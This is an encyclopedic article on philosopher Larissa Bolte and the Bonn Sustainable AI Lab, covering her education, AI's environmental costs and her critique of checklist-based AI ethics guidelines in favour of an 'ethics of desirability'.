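# Larissa Bolte: Career and Work on the Ethics of Sustainable AI

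## Education in Bonn and entry into the Sustainable AI Lab, to 2022

Larissa Bolte is a philosopher at the University of Bonn in Germany who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, particularly what "sustainability" means when applied to AI. She belongs to the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, a research group within the university's Institute for Science and Ethics. The university still listed her among the institute's scientific staff in December 2025.

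Sustainable AI is the field that studies both the use of AI for sustainability goals and the environmental and social harms of AI itself. In the abstract for a February 2025 webinar, Illinois Tech's *Sustainable AI* (2025), Bolte explained that the field concerns philosophers because weighing these benefits against the harms is a task for ethics. Other people at the lab measure the harms, while Bolte works on the conceptual questions of whether to judge a single AI model or the whole system around it, and what kind of ethics suits that task.

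### Studies and student posts

Bolte studied in Bonn throughout. According to the CV on the University of Bonn's *Larissa Bolte, M.A.* (2023), she earned a BA in 2019, with a major in philosophy and a minor in psychology, and an MA in philosophy in 2021. Her final grades were 1.2 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the best German mark. The CV is dated April 2023, although its latest entry is from that September. It lists no thesis titles, so it is unclear from the CV whether she already worked on sustainability as a student.

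In 2018–19 Bolte was a student assistant at the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences, a documentation centre for bioethics at the university. She then tutored for the Institute for Philosophy, in logic and moral philosophy in 2019–20 and in logic again in 2020–21. In 2020–21 she also worked as a student assistant at the Institute for Science and Ethics. This last job mattered most, because the AI ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who had come to Bonn to build up research on sustainable AI, became the institute's director in February 2021.

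Van Wynsberghe's first large public event at Bonn was an online conference from 15 to 17 June 2021. The University of Bonn's press release, *World's first conference on Sustainable AI* (2021), lists van Wynsberghe and Bolte as contacts. Bolte's biography for *Exposing AI as a World Object through Interdisciplinarity*, a panel discussion in April 2023, confirms that she co-organised the conference. The organisers gathered contributions from computer science, philosophy, law and the social sciences, and wanted the speakers to discuss how to measure the environmental harm AI causes and how that harm affects later generations. The programme also included the more basic questions of why sustainability is a value at all and how far one can rely on the concept. Bolte later took up these questions in her own work.

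A special issue of the journal *Sustainability* grew out of the conference. Bolte edited it with van Wynsberghe, J. Nachid and Tijs Vandemeulebroucke, an ethicist who had joined the Bonn group in 2021. Their editorial appeared in 2022, and MDPI published the collection as a book in 2023.

### The Humboldt Professorship and the founding of the lab

The money came from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which the German federal government funds to bring researchers from abroad to Germany. In November 2020 the University of Bonn (2020) announced that the foundation had chosen van Wynsberghe, then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, for a Humboldt Professorship. The award carries 3.5 million euros, and the university described it as the best-endowed research prize in Germany. Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn who had worked with van Wynsberghe for years, played a major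 part in the nomination. The university created a new chair for her in the applied ethics of artificial intelligence, and she took up the chair and the directorship of the institute on 1 February 2021. She said she wanted to make Bonn "the global hub for Sustainable AI research".

The lab followed in November 2021. Its members first presented themselves at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, where they worked with the artist Roosmarijn Pallandt on a night-time sound installation made from the vibrations of plants and trees. The University of Bonn's *Addressing the effects of AI on nature* (2021), which announced the visit, gave 25 November as the date of the official launch. Patricia Espinosa, then head of the UN's climate secretariat, was among the speakers at the opening, according to the University of Bonn's *Sustainable AI Lab officially opened*.

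Van Wynsberghe set up the lab as a place where researchers from several disciplines work on joint projects about the environmental, social and economic costs of designing, developing and using AI. Its founding questions included what justifies treating sustainability as a value, how to measure AI's impacts, and what to advise policymakers. Four years later, the Lamarr Institute's *Bonn Sustainable AI Lab at IWE* (2025) puts measuring environmental impacts first and does not mention the question of justification. Bolte's own publications show that the philosophical work continued, but it is only one part of what the lab does.

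### Two branches of Sustainable AI

The group takes its basic vocabulary from an article van Wynsberghe published in 2021, early in her Bonn appointment. The article divided Sustainable AI into two branches.

The first is AI *for* sustainability, which means using AI as a tool for an environmental or social goal, such as cutting a large factory's energy consumption. The second is the sustainability *of* AI, which concerns the tool's own negative effects. Training an AI model, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal settings using large amounts of data, takes electricity, and generating that electricity usually releases carbon dioxide.

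A single system can involve both branches. A model that predicts floods is AI for sustainability because of its purpose, while the emissions from its training concern the sustainability of AI. Van Wynsberghe complained that researchers had written a great deal about the first branch and very little about the second. She argued that nobody can achieve AI for sustainability without attending to the sustainability of AI, since the harm a system causes may cancel its benefits. She also held that assessments of sustainability should cover a system's whole life, from the first idea to its use and governance, and that societies can choose whether to use AI for a given task.

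The call for papers for the special issue *Towards the Sustainability of AI* opened with the distinction, and the German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina still credits van Wynsberghe with it in *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a profile written after she became a member in 2025. Heidelberg University's *Sustainable AI, Five Years Later* (2026), which announces a lecture by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, calls the 2021 article a landmark, though Metcalf works at the Bonn institute and so is not an independent judge. Sophia Falk, an economist and doctoral candidate at the lab, was more critical in a 2023 paper with van Wynsberghe, arguing that people had used terms such as "Sustainable AI" so freely that the words had lost their meaning. Bolte works on what "sustainable" requires, which the two labels do not settle.

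### What the costs are

The Bonn Sustainable AI Lab's web page *About Sustainable AI* lists carbon emissions, mining and electronic waste as examples of the damage AI causes. Data centres also consume water when they operate. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) puts the 2025 carbon footprint of AI systems at 32.6 to 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide and their water footprint at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. In both ranges the upper figure is more than twice the lower one, which gives some idea of how little technology companies disclose.

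*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lithium, tantalum and rare earths among the raw materials for AI hardware. Extracting them destroys habitats and pollutes water. Each new generation of chips makes the previous one obsolete, and large data centres discard many old chips. Old hardware contains hazardous substances, as well as valuable materials that go to waste if nobody recovers them.

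Falk's research at the lab shows how these environmental impacts can diverge. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) is a life cycle assessment of the Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that came out in 2020 and was the most widely used chip for training AI until late 2023. A life cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental burdens from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal. Most earlier studies had counted only carbon and had borrowed their hardware data from comparable equipment. Falk and colleagues took the card apart, ground up most of its components, dissolved the samples in acid and measured which elements they contained. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an analysis of the same card found 32 elements, with heavy metals making up about 90 per cent of the hardware and precious metals present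 only in traces.

Falk and colleagues estimated the burden of training an AI model from the lifetime burden of one card. They assumed that a card runs continuously for three years, divided its lifetime burden by those 26,280 hours, and multiplied the result by the GPU hours that training took. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, they used 57 million GPU hours, equal to the full lifetimes of about 2,170 cards.

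The study then compared 16 kinds of environmental impact. Running the cards caused 96.8 per cent of the contribution to climate change, while making them caused less than 3 per cent. Manufacturing, which in this study includes mining, caused 94.5 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity. Most of that came from the heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip. It is 98 per cent copper by weight, and copper mining and processing can release toxic by-products. Moving training to clean electricity would therefore greatly reduce the climate impact but leave most of the toxicity unchanged. Using the cards for longer would reduce the toxicity, since cutting their life from three years to one roughly tripled it.

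The totals for GPT-4 are rough because Falk and colleagues relied on unofficial estimates of the training hours, which OpenAI has not published, and counted only the GPU cards, not the servers, cooling or buildings. An error in the hours would change the totals but not the split between running and making the cards, because both grow with the hours. The figures for waste are weaker because the available data leave out illegal dumping. Disposal accounts for less than 2 per cent of most impacts in these figures, but the true share is probably higher.

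The measurements have a further limit that better data on the card would not remove. The unit for cancer-related toxicity does not distinguish between severe harm to one person and slight harm to a million, or show where those people live. Falk and colleagues think the harm probably falls on communities near mines and factories, many of which have little access to AI services, while the main users live in richer economies. They treat this as a question of environmental justice, the sort of question that philosophers at the lab were there to work on.

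### Van Wynsberghe and Vandemeulebroucke

Two colleagues shaped the setting in which Bolte began to publish, and both had come to AI through work on care robots. Van Wynsberghe, a Canadian, studied cell biology before moving to applied ethics and bioethics. Her 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Twente was about how to design care robots ethically. The CV on the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe* (2023) lists care ethics and value sensitive design among her specialities. Care ethics starts from relationships of dependence and attention between people, whereas other moral theories start from general rules. Value sensitive design means building moral values into a technology during its development.

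Van Wynsberghe also had policy experience. She co-founded the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in 2015 and served as a rapporteur for the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020. She headed the institute and the lab, and became Bolte's doctoral supervisor.

Vandemeulebroucke had a background in theology, philosophy and healthcare. He studied at KU Leuven in Belgium and completed a doctorate in biomedical sciences there in 2019, on the ethics of robots that assist older people. His dissertation won an award from Microsoft and the Pontifical Academy for Life in 2020, according to the University of Bonn's *Dr. Tijs Vandemeulebroucke* (2022). His doctoral research included focus groups with older adults in Flanders. In a 2021 article, summarised on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he criticised two common attitudes to such robots. Some people romanticise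 care and forget how much technology it already involves. Others present the robots as the inevitable next step, so that the only question left is how to introduce them.

Vandemeulebroucke's project in Bonn was a "global care-ethical approach" to sustainable AI in healthcare, according to his slides, *AI and Sustainability* (2023). It considered the use of AI in a hospital alongside the effects of making and recycling the hardware on communities elsewhere. In the accompanying talk, he called his technical knowledge of AI "quite minimal" and described his approach as societal and political. He also draws on critical theory of technology, which examines how social interests and power shape technical devices. In a later article, *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine*, Vandemeulebroucke (2024) objected that most ethical approaches in medicine take a "local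 isolationist view" of AI, examining a system where people use it and overlooking its effects on the rest of the world.

Bolte joined them as a doctoral student and research associate in 2022. That year the three published their first article together, in which they argued that AI ethics should ask not only how to make a given technology safe but also which technologies are worth having.

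## The 2022 paper on the limits of AI ethics guidelines

In *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe criticised the guidelines that governments, companies and advocacy groups had written for the ethical use of AI. The article appeared in April 2022 in the special issue of *Sustainability* that Bolte co-edited. All three developed the ideas, Bolte wrote the original draft, and her two colleagues revised it and supervised the work. The two terms in the title came from medical ethics, where Vandemeulebroucke and two other co-authors had used them in a short commentary on psychiatric consultations by video.

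### What the guidelines left out

By March 2022, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, had listed 167 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Most set out principles such as privacy, fairness and transparency, and few dealt with the environment. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues had reviewed 84 such documents and found that 14 mentioned sustainability. Bolte and colleagues noted that only one briefly mentioned prioritizing environmental protection, and only one other referred to AI's ecological footprint.

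The count of 14 may be slightly too high. In *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum went back to the review and could identify only 12 of the 14 documents. One of those did not cover sustainability, which left 11.

Bolte and colleagues thought that the guidelines had flaws in their method as well as a missing topic, which could easily be added to a list of principles. They relied on two earlier critics, one of whom, Thilo Hagendorff, had observed that guidelines treat technical artefacts as isolated objects that experts can improve with technical solutions. As a result, developers see ethics as an obstacle to progress rather than something that could help define it, and indirect effects such as environmental damage are overlooked.

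Brent Mittelstadt had argued that principles work better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share a goal, the patient's well-being, and have a long record of past decisions that helps them interpret a principle in a particular case. AI developers have neither, so a word such as "fairness" gives them little guidance.

### The SustAIn report

Bolte and colleagues tested these criticisms on *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für künstliche Intelligenz*, a German report from December 2021 in which Rohde, Wagner and colleagues proposed criteria for judging the sustainability of AI. The report came from SustAIn, a project funded by the German environment ministry and run by the Institute for Ecological Economy Research, AlgorithmWatch and the Technical University of Berlin. As far as Bolte and colleagues knew, it was the first AI ethics document for policymakers that centred on sustainability. This made it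 a favourable case for the guidelines, so a fault in it would count for more than a fault in a document that ignored the environment.

Rohde and colleagues used the common "three pillars" model, which divides sustainability into social, economic and ecological parts. They called AI sustainable when its development and use respect planetary boundaries, do not reinforce problematic economic dynamics and do not endanger social cohesion. Planetary boundaries are limits on environmental change beyond which the ecosystems that people depend on may become unstable. From this definition and the existing literature the project drew up 13 criteria:

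| Pillar | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Social | Transparency and responsibility; non-discrimination and fairness; technical reliability and human oversight; self-determination and data protection; inclusive and participatory design; cultural sensitivity |
| Economic | Market diversity and use of innovation potential; distribution effects in target markets; working conditions and jobs |
| Ecological | Energy consumption; carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gas emissions; sustainability potential in use; indirect resource consumption |

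Each criterion has indicators, such as the share of its hardware that an organisation recycles. Another group covers how an organisation handles AI in general, for example whether it has a code of conduct.

Bolte and colleagues welcomed the report as a step forward. It grouped familiar concerns such as fairness and privacy under sustainability, which suggested to them that sustainability might unify AI ethics. But they argued that the report had not achieved this, and they made two criticisms of it.

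### Checklist ethics

Bolte and colleagues first criticized AI ethics guidelines for checklist ethics, which presents ethics as a list of separate requirements with no rule for weighing them against each other. They asked whether a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another, and how many criteria a system must meet to be called "sustainable".

In a hypothetical case, a bus company uses an AI model to predict where passengers will want to travel. The model is small, uses little electricity and collects little personal data, but it predicts badly in poor districts, where fewer people use the company's app. It meets twelve of the thirteen criteria, failing only on non-discrimination. The company then gathers much more data and trains a larger model, which serves all districts equally well but fails on energy consumption and data protection, so it meets eleven. Counting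 favours the first model only if every criterion matters equally, which the list does not establish.

The criticism applied well beyond SustAIn, and van Wynsberghe was partly criticising her own earlier work. The article's first example of a checklist is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) from the European Commission's expert group, for which she had been a rapporteur. The article also cites her 2013 paper on care robots as an example of work that favours translating values into design requirements.

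Rohde and colleagues knew about this problem and gave an example close to the bus case. Collecting little data protects privacy and saves resources, but a diverse data set may require more data. They admitted that indicators capture such interactions poorly and offered their list as a starting point for discussion. They also ranked the pillars so that the economy has to serve social and ecological goals. This ranking would stop the bus company from defending either model on grounds of profit, but it would not help the company choose between them, because fairness, privacy and energy use all belong to the two higher pillars.

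Bolte and colleagues also found the basis of the ranking unclear. In the report, Rohde and colleagues define ecological sustainability by humanity's room for action, which makes nature valuable because people need it. Yet they also call for just treatment of nature and expect the economy to reconcile ecological limits with human needs. Bolte and colleagues argued that if ecological concerns were simply part of social ones, there would be nothing to reconcile. This argument is weaker than the rest of their criticism, since the needs of people alive today can conflict with those of later generations even if only people matter. But Bolte and colleagues are right that the report leaves unclear whether people owe anything to nature for its own sake. The answer affects what a developer should do when a system harms a species that nobody uses.

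### Ethics of carefulness

The second charge was that the report followed an ethics of carefulness. This approach takes a technology as given and tries to make its design and use safe. On this view, society has to adapt to AI, and the ethicist's task is to limit the damage.

Bolte and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge. First, the report's definition of sustainable AI is negative, listing harms to avoid without saying what AI should be for. Second, the criteria apply mainly to particular AI systems and the organisations that build or use them, so applying them cannot reveal problems of scale. Farming and clothing production do far more damage as mass industries than as small trades, and they expected the same of "mass AI". A thousand efficient models would each pass an energy test but together may use more electricity than one wasteful model. Bolte and colleagues therefore wanted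 ethicists to ask whether a new system is justifiable at all, given how much AI already exists.

They traced both charges to an isolationist view, the assumption that technical experts can assess and improve an AI model apart from its surroundings. Someone who looks at a model this way will naturally list the properties it should have without asking why anyone is building it.

The report only partly supports this. Rohde and colleagues called their own perspective "embedded". They rejected the idea of AI as a neutral tool and described it as a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and resources that make it work. They distinguished between the AI system, its application and society as a whole, and planned a separate instrument for judging government policy. They even suggested that companies check how sensible a proposed use of AI is in terms of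 sustainability. Their account of social sustainability drew on the capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do with their lives. They chose this approach so they could state the goal positively. Bolte and colleagues do not discuss these passages.

The criticism applies better to the criteria than to the theory behind them. Rohde and colleagues said they wanted indicators for concrete AI systems and minimum requirements for all such systems. They also said that indicators could never fully capture their wider idea of social sustainability.

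Bolte and colleagues conceded that there is also a good reason to judge single systems: it shows where someone can intervene and who is responsible for doing so. The bus company can choose a smaller model, but it cannot decide how much electricity a country should use for AI.

### Feenberg and the ethics of desirability

As an alternative, Bolte and colleagues proposed an ethics of desirability, focused on what technological path is worth taking and who decides. They took their account of technology from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who works in critical theory of technology, an approach Vandemeulebroucke also draws on. For Feenberg, even calling a device "efficient" is a social judgement, because it depends on what people want the device to do, and some people have more say in that than others.

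Feenberg distinguishes two ways for a technology to meet a new demand. Engineers can add a separate part, which makes the device more complicated and expensive. They can also redesign the device so that one feature serves several purposes, which Feenberg calls concretisation.

His example is an energy-efficient house. A house provides shelter, warmth and light, and a builder can supply each separately with walls, a heater and lamps. In the energy-efficient house, turning the building towards the sun contributes to all three. The demand for energy efficiency led builders to this design, and Bolte and colleagues add that a demand for the cheapest possible house would probably have led to a different one. The house was therefore not bound to develop in one direction.

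Bolte and colleagues see current AI ethics as adding one requirement to another. Guidelines require accurate models, which need huge amounts of training data, and then also require low energy use. These requirements conflict because developers consider ethics only after they have chosen their approach. Weaker groups had no part in that choice, so their needs look like burdensome extras. An ethics of desirability would include people who live near mines or waste sites, as well as natural environments, and would consider what is good for them as well as how to harm them less. Bolte and colleagues do not explain how an environment could express what it wants, or who would speak for it.

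The house example is also limited because energy efficiency is a single goal that an engineer can measure. Sustainability could guide AI in the same way only if it were equally clear, as Bolte and colleagues say. In the last part of their argument, they try to supply a concept of sustainability that is clear enough.

### Sustainability as a property of complex systems

Bolte and colleagues define a complex system as many elements and actors that interact, exchange information with each other and their environment, and can change their internal structure in response. The elements may be organisms, natural environments or technologies, and the actors may be individuals, companies or political institutions. They then describe sustainability as a measure for maintaining the organisation and structure of a system that can develop along several paths. The definition was inspired by Crojethovich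 and Rescia's work on cities as social and ecological systems.

Under this definition, the three pillars become aspects of one question, whether AI helps maintain a given system or disrupts it. An ethicist can ask this about a town, a company, a country or the whole planet, and can still study a single model as part of the larger system.

The definition also makes "sustainable AI system" a poor description. If an AI model is only an object, it is not a complex system and cannot be sustainable in this sense, so "responsible" or "trustworthy" would be a better word. If it is a complex system, calling it sustainable means only that it can keep itself going. That is no reason to want it, since a surveillance network that nobody could dismantle would also be sustainable. Bolte and colleagues care about whether AI helps to maintain other systems worth maintaining.

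Their definition does not specify which systems those are. They acknowledge that it is only descriptive and needs a separate moral theory, which they did not have room to develop. They use an old dispute between weak and strong sustainability to show what such a theory would have to settle.

Supporters of weak sustainability accept the loss of natural resources as long as people replace them with something of equal value, such as machines or skills. Supporters of strong sustainability reply that some parts of nature have no artificial substitute. Suppose a company wants to clear a forest for a data centre. This is acceptable on the weak view if the data centre adds at least as much value as clearing the forest destroys, but wrong on the strong view if the forest provides something irreplaceable, such as the last habitat of a species. In systems terms, supporters of weak sustainability want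 to maintain the growing economy, while supporters of strong sustainability want to maintain the ecosystem, or at least parts of it.

Bolte and colleagues do not choose between the two views. They ask which one the SustAIn report favours. In that report, Rohde and colleagues describe both without formally adopting either, though their requirement that AI stay within planetary boundaries puts them closer to the strong view.

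Without such a choice, the systems approach still leaves the problem of weighing competing goals. A data centre in a dry region may support the local economy but drain the groundwater. On a checklist, the town would score well on jobs and badly on resources, with no way to combine the scores. Under the systems approach, it would have to maintain both its economy and its ecosystem, with no way to choose between them. A model of the whole region could at least show that the economy will fail once the water runs out, which separate scores would hide. But if either system could survive at the other's expense, the town would still need to make a moral judgement.

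Bolte and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to model the relevant social, economic and natural systems, while ethicists had to decide which of these systems deserve protection and explain how to justify such a decision. The two tasks depend on each other because ethics determines which systems are worth modelling and the models show which can survive together.

### Owe and Baum on what to sustain

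Andrea Owe and Seth Baum, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. They point out that sustainability has no moral content of its own. For example, a sprinter's speed is unsustainable, but there is nothing wrong with it. Anyone who uses the word as praise should therefore say what ought to last, why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves.

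Owe and Baum searched Google Scholar in September 2021 and found 82 relevant publications on AI and sustainability. They classified 56 as valuing only humans for their own sake and 10 as also valuing other living things or ecosystems. The other 16 were too vague to classify. Seventy-four gave no time scale, and none specified how much effort sustainability deserves. They read only the abstract and introduction of most publications and skimmed the rest, so they may have missed some statements. Seven publications were about sustaining the AI system itself, the sense of sustainability that Bolte and colleagues thought uninteresting.

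The 2022 paper does not cite Owe and Baum and would not fully meet their demands. It identifies what kind of thing can be sustainable but leaves open which systems should last, for how long, and how much should be given up to sustain them.

Owe and Baum argue that some nonhuman things matter for their own sake and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. They also regard sustainability as a minimum standard, because a society that lived forever at bare subsistence would meet it. They would prefer to make the long-term future as good as possible, which they think eventually means expanding into space.

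This is a difficulty for the plan to let sustainability guide an ethics of desirability, because people can know which systems to maintain without knowing how to improve them. Owe and Baum also doubt that social justice among people alive today, though it may be important for other reasons, has much to do with whether later generations can sustain themselves. If they are right, several of SustAIn's social criteria concern something other than sustainability, and the concept is too narrow to unite AI ethics. Bolte and colleagues could answer that a society is a system and that injustice may destabilise it. They would need evidence that it does, and this answer would not apply to an unjust society that is stable.

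### SustAIn after 2022

In *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI*, Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2023) expanded the project's original 13 criteria to 19, with 67 indicators. The six new criteria cover how organisations govern their AI. The framework also added the ecological system as a fourth level of analysis. The paper cites Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe in support of studying society, technology and nature together, but does not respond to their criticisms.

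Rohde and colleagues largely agreed with their critics on the weighing problem. Moving computation to large cloud data centres, for example, may save energy but strengthen the few companies that dominate the market. They wrote that some such conflicts cannot be fully resolved and that society would have to negotiate which criteria come first. Bolte and colleagues had looked for a concept that would settle priorities, whereas Rohde and colleagues left them to a political process. The two approaches could be compatible, since an ethics of desirability also covers the question of who decides.

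The practical guidance in AlgorithmWatch's *AI and the Challenge of Sustainability* (2023) still takes the form of a "requirements checklist" for each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to use. Before the first list, however, AlgorithmWatch tells developers to consider whether the task needs a complex AI system at all. This is close to the question that Bolte and colleagues wanted ethicists to ask, although here the organisation that wants the system answers it alone.

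The project also turned its criteria into a scored online questionnaire of up to 66 questions. AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023) explains that organisations receive results in traffic-light colours and advice on what to improve. Four organisations that develop AI tried an early version on condition that the project did not publish their data, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the questionnaire changed what they built.

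SustAIn ended in January 2024, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn*, the questionnaire is still available online. In *Impact Matters!* (2026), other researchers describe an audit that covers more than the AI system. It uses interviews to examine the entire project, including its governance, for effects on sustainability and the public interest.

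## The doctoral project and present role, 2022 to 2026

Bolte's doctoral dissertation follows up a suspicion raised in the 2022 paper that taking sustainability seriously would mean changing how people think about AI ethics, AI regulation and AI itself. The fullest public description of the project is *Conceptual Foundations of Sustainability. A Sustainability Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Bolte, 2023), an extended abstract in volume 3637 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings. Bolte wrote it for the early career symposium at FOIS, a conference on formal ontology in information systems held in Sherbrooke, Canada, in July 2023. It seems to be her only solo publication. In it she sets out questions and a method, and the only result she reports is the 2022 paper.

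### The two phases

The main question is how sustainability, used as a "theoretical lens", can inform Sustainable AI as a new paradigm for AI ethics. Bolte divided the work into two phases.

Phase one is about sustainability and hardly mentions AI. Bolte planned to collect definitions of sustainability from the literature and compare the aims, norms and goods they put forward. She also wanted to find out what each author must assume about the world for the definition to make sense. From this she would build a framework consisting of a list of the concerns that sustainability raises and a model of the world in which those concerns can arise.

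In phase two, Bolte planned to apply the framework to AI ethics. She would identify the field's broader movements, rather than go through issues such as privacy and bias one by one, and ask whether each movement can answer sustainability concerns. She would then revise the ordinary idea of what AI is. Her 2024 paper with van Wynsberghe takes up the survey of movements.

The plan differs on one important point from the 2022 paper, in which Bolte and her colleagues called their definition of sustainability purely descriptive and said that it needed a separate moral theory. A year later Bolte asked which moral demands are "implied by or inherent to" sustainability, which suggests that the concept has some moral content of its own. Aurélie Halsband had argued in the special issue that Bolte co-edited that justice between generations is the moral core of sustainability. The abstract leaves open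 whether Halsband is right. If she is, anyone who calls a practice sustainable although it ruins later generations is misusing the word. But if Owe and Baum are right that sustainability has no moral content of its own, phase one can only catalogue the values that different authors have added to it.

Bolte justified the project by pointing out that comprehensive frameworks for identifying and evaluating AI's environmental and social costs were largely missing. A later literature review, *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026), gives her some support. It analysed 92 papers on AI's environmental impact, found through a Scopus search in March 2024. All of them discussed energy use and emissions, but only 22 dealt with raw materials or electronic waste, five with water, and four with both water and materials. The 2022 paper by Bolte and colleagues was one of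 the four. Most of the papers came from computer science, engineering and the natural sciences, most proposed solutions were technical, and few papers engaged with ethical theory. Kudina and colleagues warn that relying on one database may have left philosophy underrepresented, so their review is better evidence about the technical literature than about philosophical work from the period.

### What "ontology" means here

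Bolte concluded that sustainability would require "a different ontology for AI" from the one in most policy documents. In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist and how they relate. Computer scientists use the word for the explicit set of categories and relations that a program or database uses to describe a subject. Bolte's use is close to both. For her, an ontology determines which aspects of a situation a moral concept picks out.

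Someone whose ontology of a speech translation app contains only the app and its developers can ask whether it translates accurately, whether it handles some accents worse than others and whether it stores recordings. They won't ask about the mine that supplied copper for the data centre, because their ontology leaves it out. They would include the mine if they thought of the app as a sociotechnical system.

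Bolte used this to explain why authors so often call AI's environmental and social costs "hidden". She argues that the costs are invisible to anyone who practises an ethics of carefulness, because that approach considers artefacts in isolation and sustainability is "simply not 'happening' at the artefact level". This is only part of the explanation, because technology companies also withhold figures on energy and water, and a better concept of AI would not make companies publish them.

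The claim about the artefact level is also too strong if taken literally, because a developer who chooses a smaller model saves electricity. A weaker claim, which is easier to defend, is that engineers can measure a model's carbon dioxide emissions but cannot tell from the model alone whether that amount is sustainable. That depends on how much everyone else emits and how much the climate can absorb.

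According to Bolte, writers on AI and sustainability were increasingly describing AI as infrastructure. Some mean the hardware that algorithms run on. Others mean that AI supports existing infrastructures, as it would if a power grid came to depend on it to balance supply and demand. Still others treat the algorithm and its surroundings as one infrastructure. Infrastructure is hard to replace once people depend on it, and Scott Robbins and van Wynsberghe had warned in the special issue that societies could become locked into an unsustainable one. Bolte called the work urgent for this reason.

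### Haslanger and the question "What is AI?"

Bolte works from the perspective of critical theory and took her method from Sally Haslanger, an American philosopher known for her work on race and gender. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) distinguished three ways of answering questions of the form "What is X?"

A conceptual project is an attempt to spell out the concept people already have, for instance by testing it against their intuitions about particular cases. In a descriptive project, researchers look at the things people call X and try to find out, usually with empirical methods, whether they belong to a common kind. In the third kind of project, researchers ask what people need the concept for and which concept would serve that purpose best. Haslanger originally called this an analytical project. In *What Are We Talking About?* (Haslanger, 2005) she renamed it "ameliorative", and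 Bolte calls it "revisionary", a word Haslanger had also used.

Haslanger's definition of gender shows how far such a revision can go. She wanted a concept that would help in the fight against injustice, so she defined women and men by their social positions, with women as the subordinate group. Under this definition, a just society would have no women or men, although it would still have females and males. Haslanger accepts this consequence because she was not trying to record what people ordinarily mean by the words.

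The three projects lead to different answers about AI. In a conceptual project, one would ask what people mean by the term, roughly any computing technology that imitates human mental abilities, and test that definition on borderline cases such as a pocket calculator. In a descriptive project, one would examine spam filters, chess programs and chatbots for important common features. Bolte instead asks what people are trying to achieve when they talk about sustainability, and how they should understand AI for that purpose. If they want to identify AI's harms and decide who is responsible for them, they need a concept that covers more than software.

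Haslanger raised the worry that her method may answer questions nobody asked. Someone who asks whether an AI system is biased and hears about copper mines may fairly complain that the subject has changed. Haslanger replied that ordinary concepts are vague enough to leave room for revision, but she set two conditions for keeping the old word. The new concept should still serve the old one's main purposes, such as explaining the central cases people use the word for. The revision also has to be politically defensible, which depends on its goals, effects and the values behind it.

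A systems concept of AI could meet the condition about meaning, since no chatbot runs without chips and electricity. But it needs a boundary, because the mines and power stations that AI depends on also supply copper for plumbing and electricity for homes. If everything connected with AI counts as part of AI, a regulator cannot tell what to regulate. People who do life cycle assessments have the same problem and solve it by stating what they count, as Falk and colleagues did. Bolte does not say in the abstract where she would set the boundary.

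The concept only tells researchers where to look, which answers a further possible objection, that a concept designed to reveal harm is bound to find it. Researchers could include mining and discover that AI's share of the damage is small. The step from moral demands to a particular ontology is harder to justify, and Bolte treated it as an open problem. One of her aims at the symposium was to find methods for deriving a suitable ontology from such demands, and for uncovering the assumptions about the world in existing definitions of sustainability.

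### AI as a "world object"

Bolte had already helped propose a revised concept of AI in the editorial for the special issue, which appeared in December 2022. She and Vandemeulebroucke wrote the draft, van Wynsberghe supervised, and all four editors revised it. The fourth editor, Jamila Nachid, had worked at the lab as a student and was by then taking a master's degree in applied ethics at Utrecht. The 2023 book *Towards the Sustainability of AI* reprints the editorial.

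The editors thought that the usual definition of AI makes people think of something digital, mental and immaterial. They urged readers to see it as a "world object", a term from the French philosopher Michel Serres for something that, in Feenberg's explanation, affects the whole world. They argued that nobody should consider software separately from the hardware it needs to run, and that hardware depends on global networks of production, supply and use. The editors described these networks as socio-environmental because they connect workers and raw materials, material because they provide the technical products, and digital because they provide the computation.

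They added that AI changes the places where people use it. It can make an activity more efficient, but it may also create rebound effects, where people respond to a saving by doing more of the same thing. For example, a delivery company that saves fuel through better route planning may lower its prices and then make more trips.

The editors said they were inviting people to shift their perspective and had not found a definition for every context. This modesty is appropriate, because smartphones, oil and container ships are world objects too. The term reminds researchers to include mines and waste sites, but it does not distinguish AI from other global industries or help anyone decide how much AI is acceptable.

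The special issue contains an editorial and twelve articles, which vary widely in approach. Anne-Laure Ligozat and colleagues recommended life cycle assessment to people who build AI for environmental purposes, while Rebecca Raper and colleagues proposed sustainability budgets for software developers. Marius Bartmann defended certain uses of AI to nudge people towards climate-friendly behaviour. The article closest to Bolte's phase one is by Gabrielle Samuel, Federica Lucivero and Lucas Somavilla. They examined how people who research, govern or work on the environmental effects of digital technology understand "environmental sustainability". They found several conceptions in use, so Bolte could not simply adopt an agreed one.

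The book also contains a short biography of Bolte. Unlike the CV on the university's website, it mentions that she spent part of her bachelor's studies at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne.

### Talks and events

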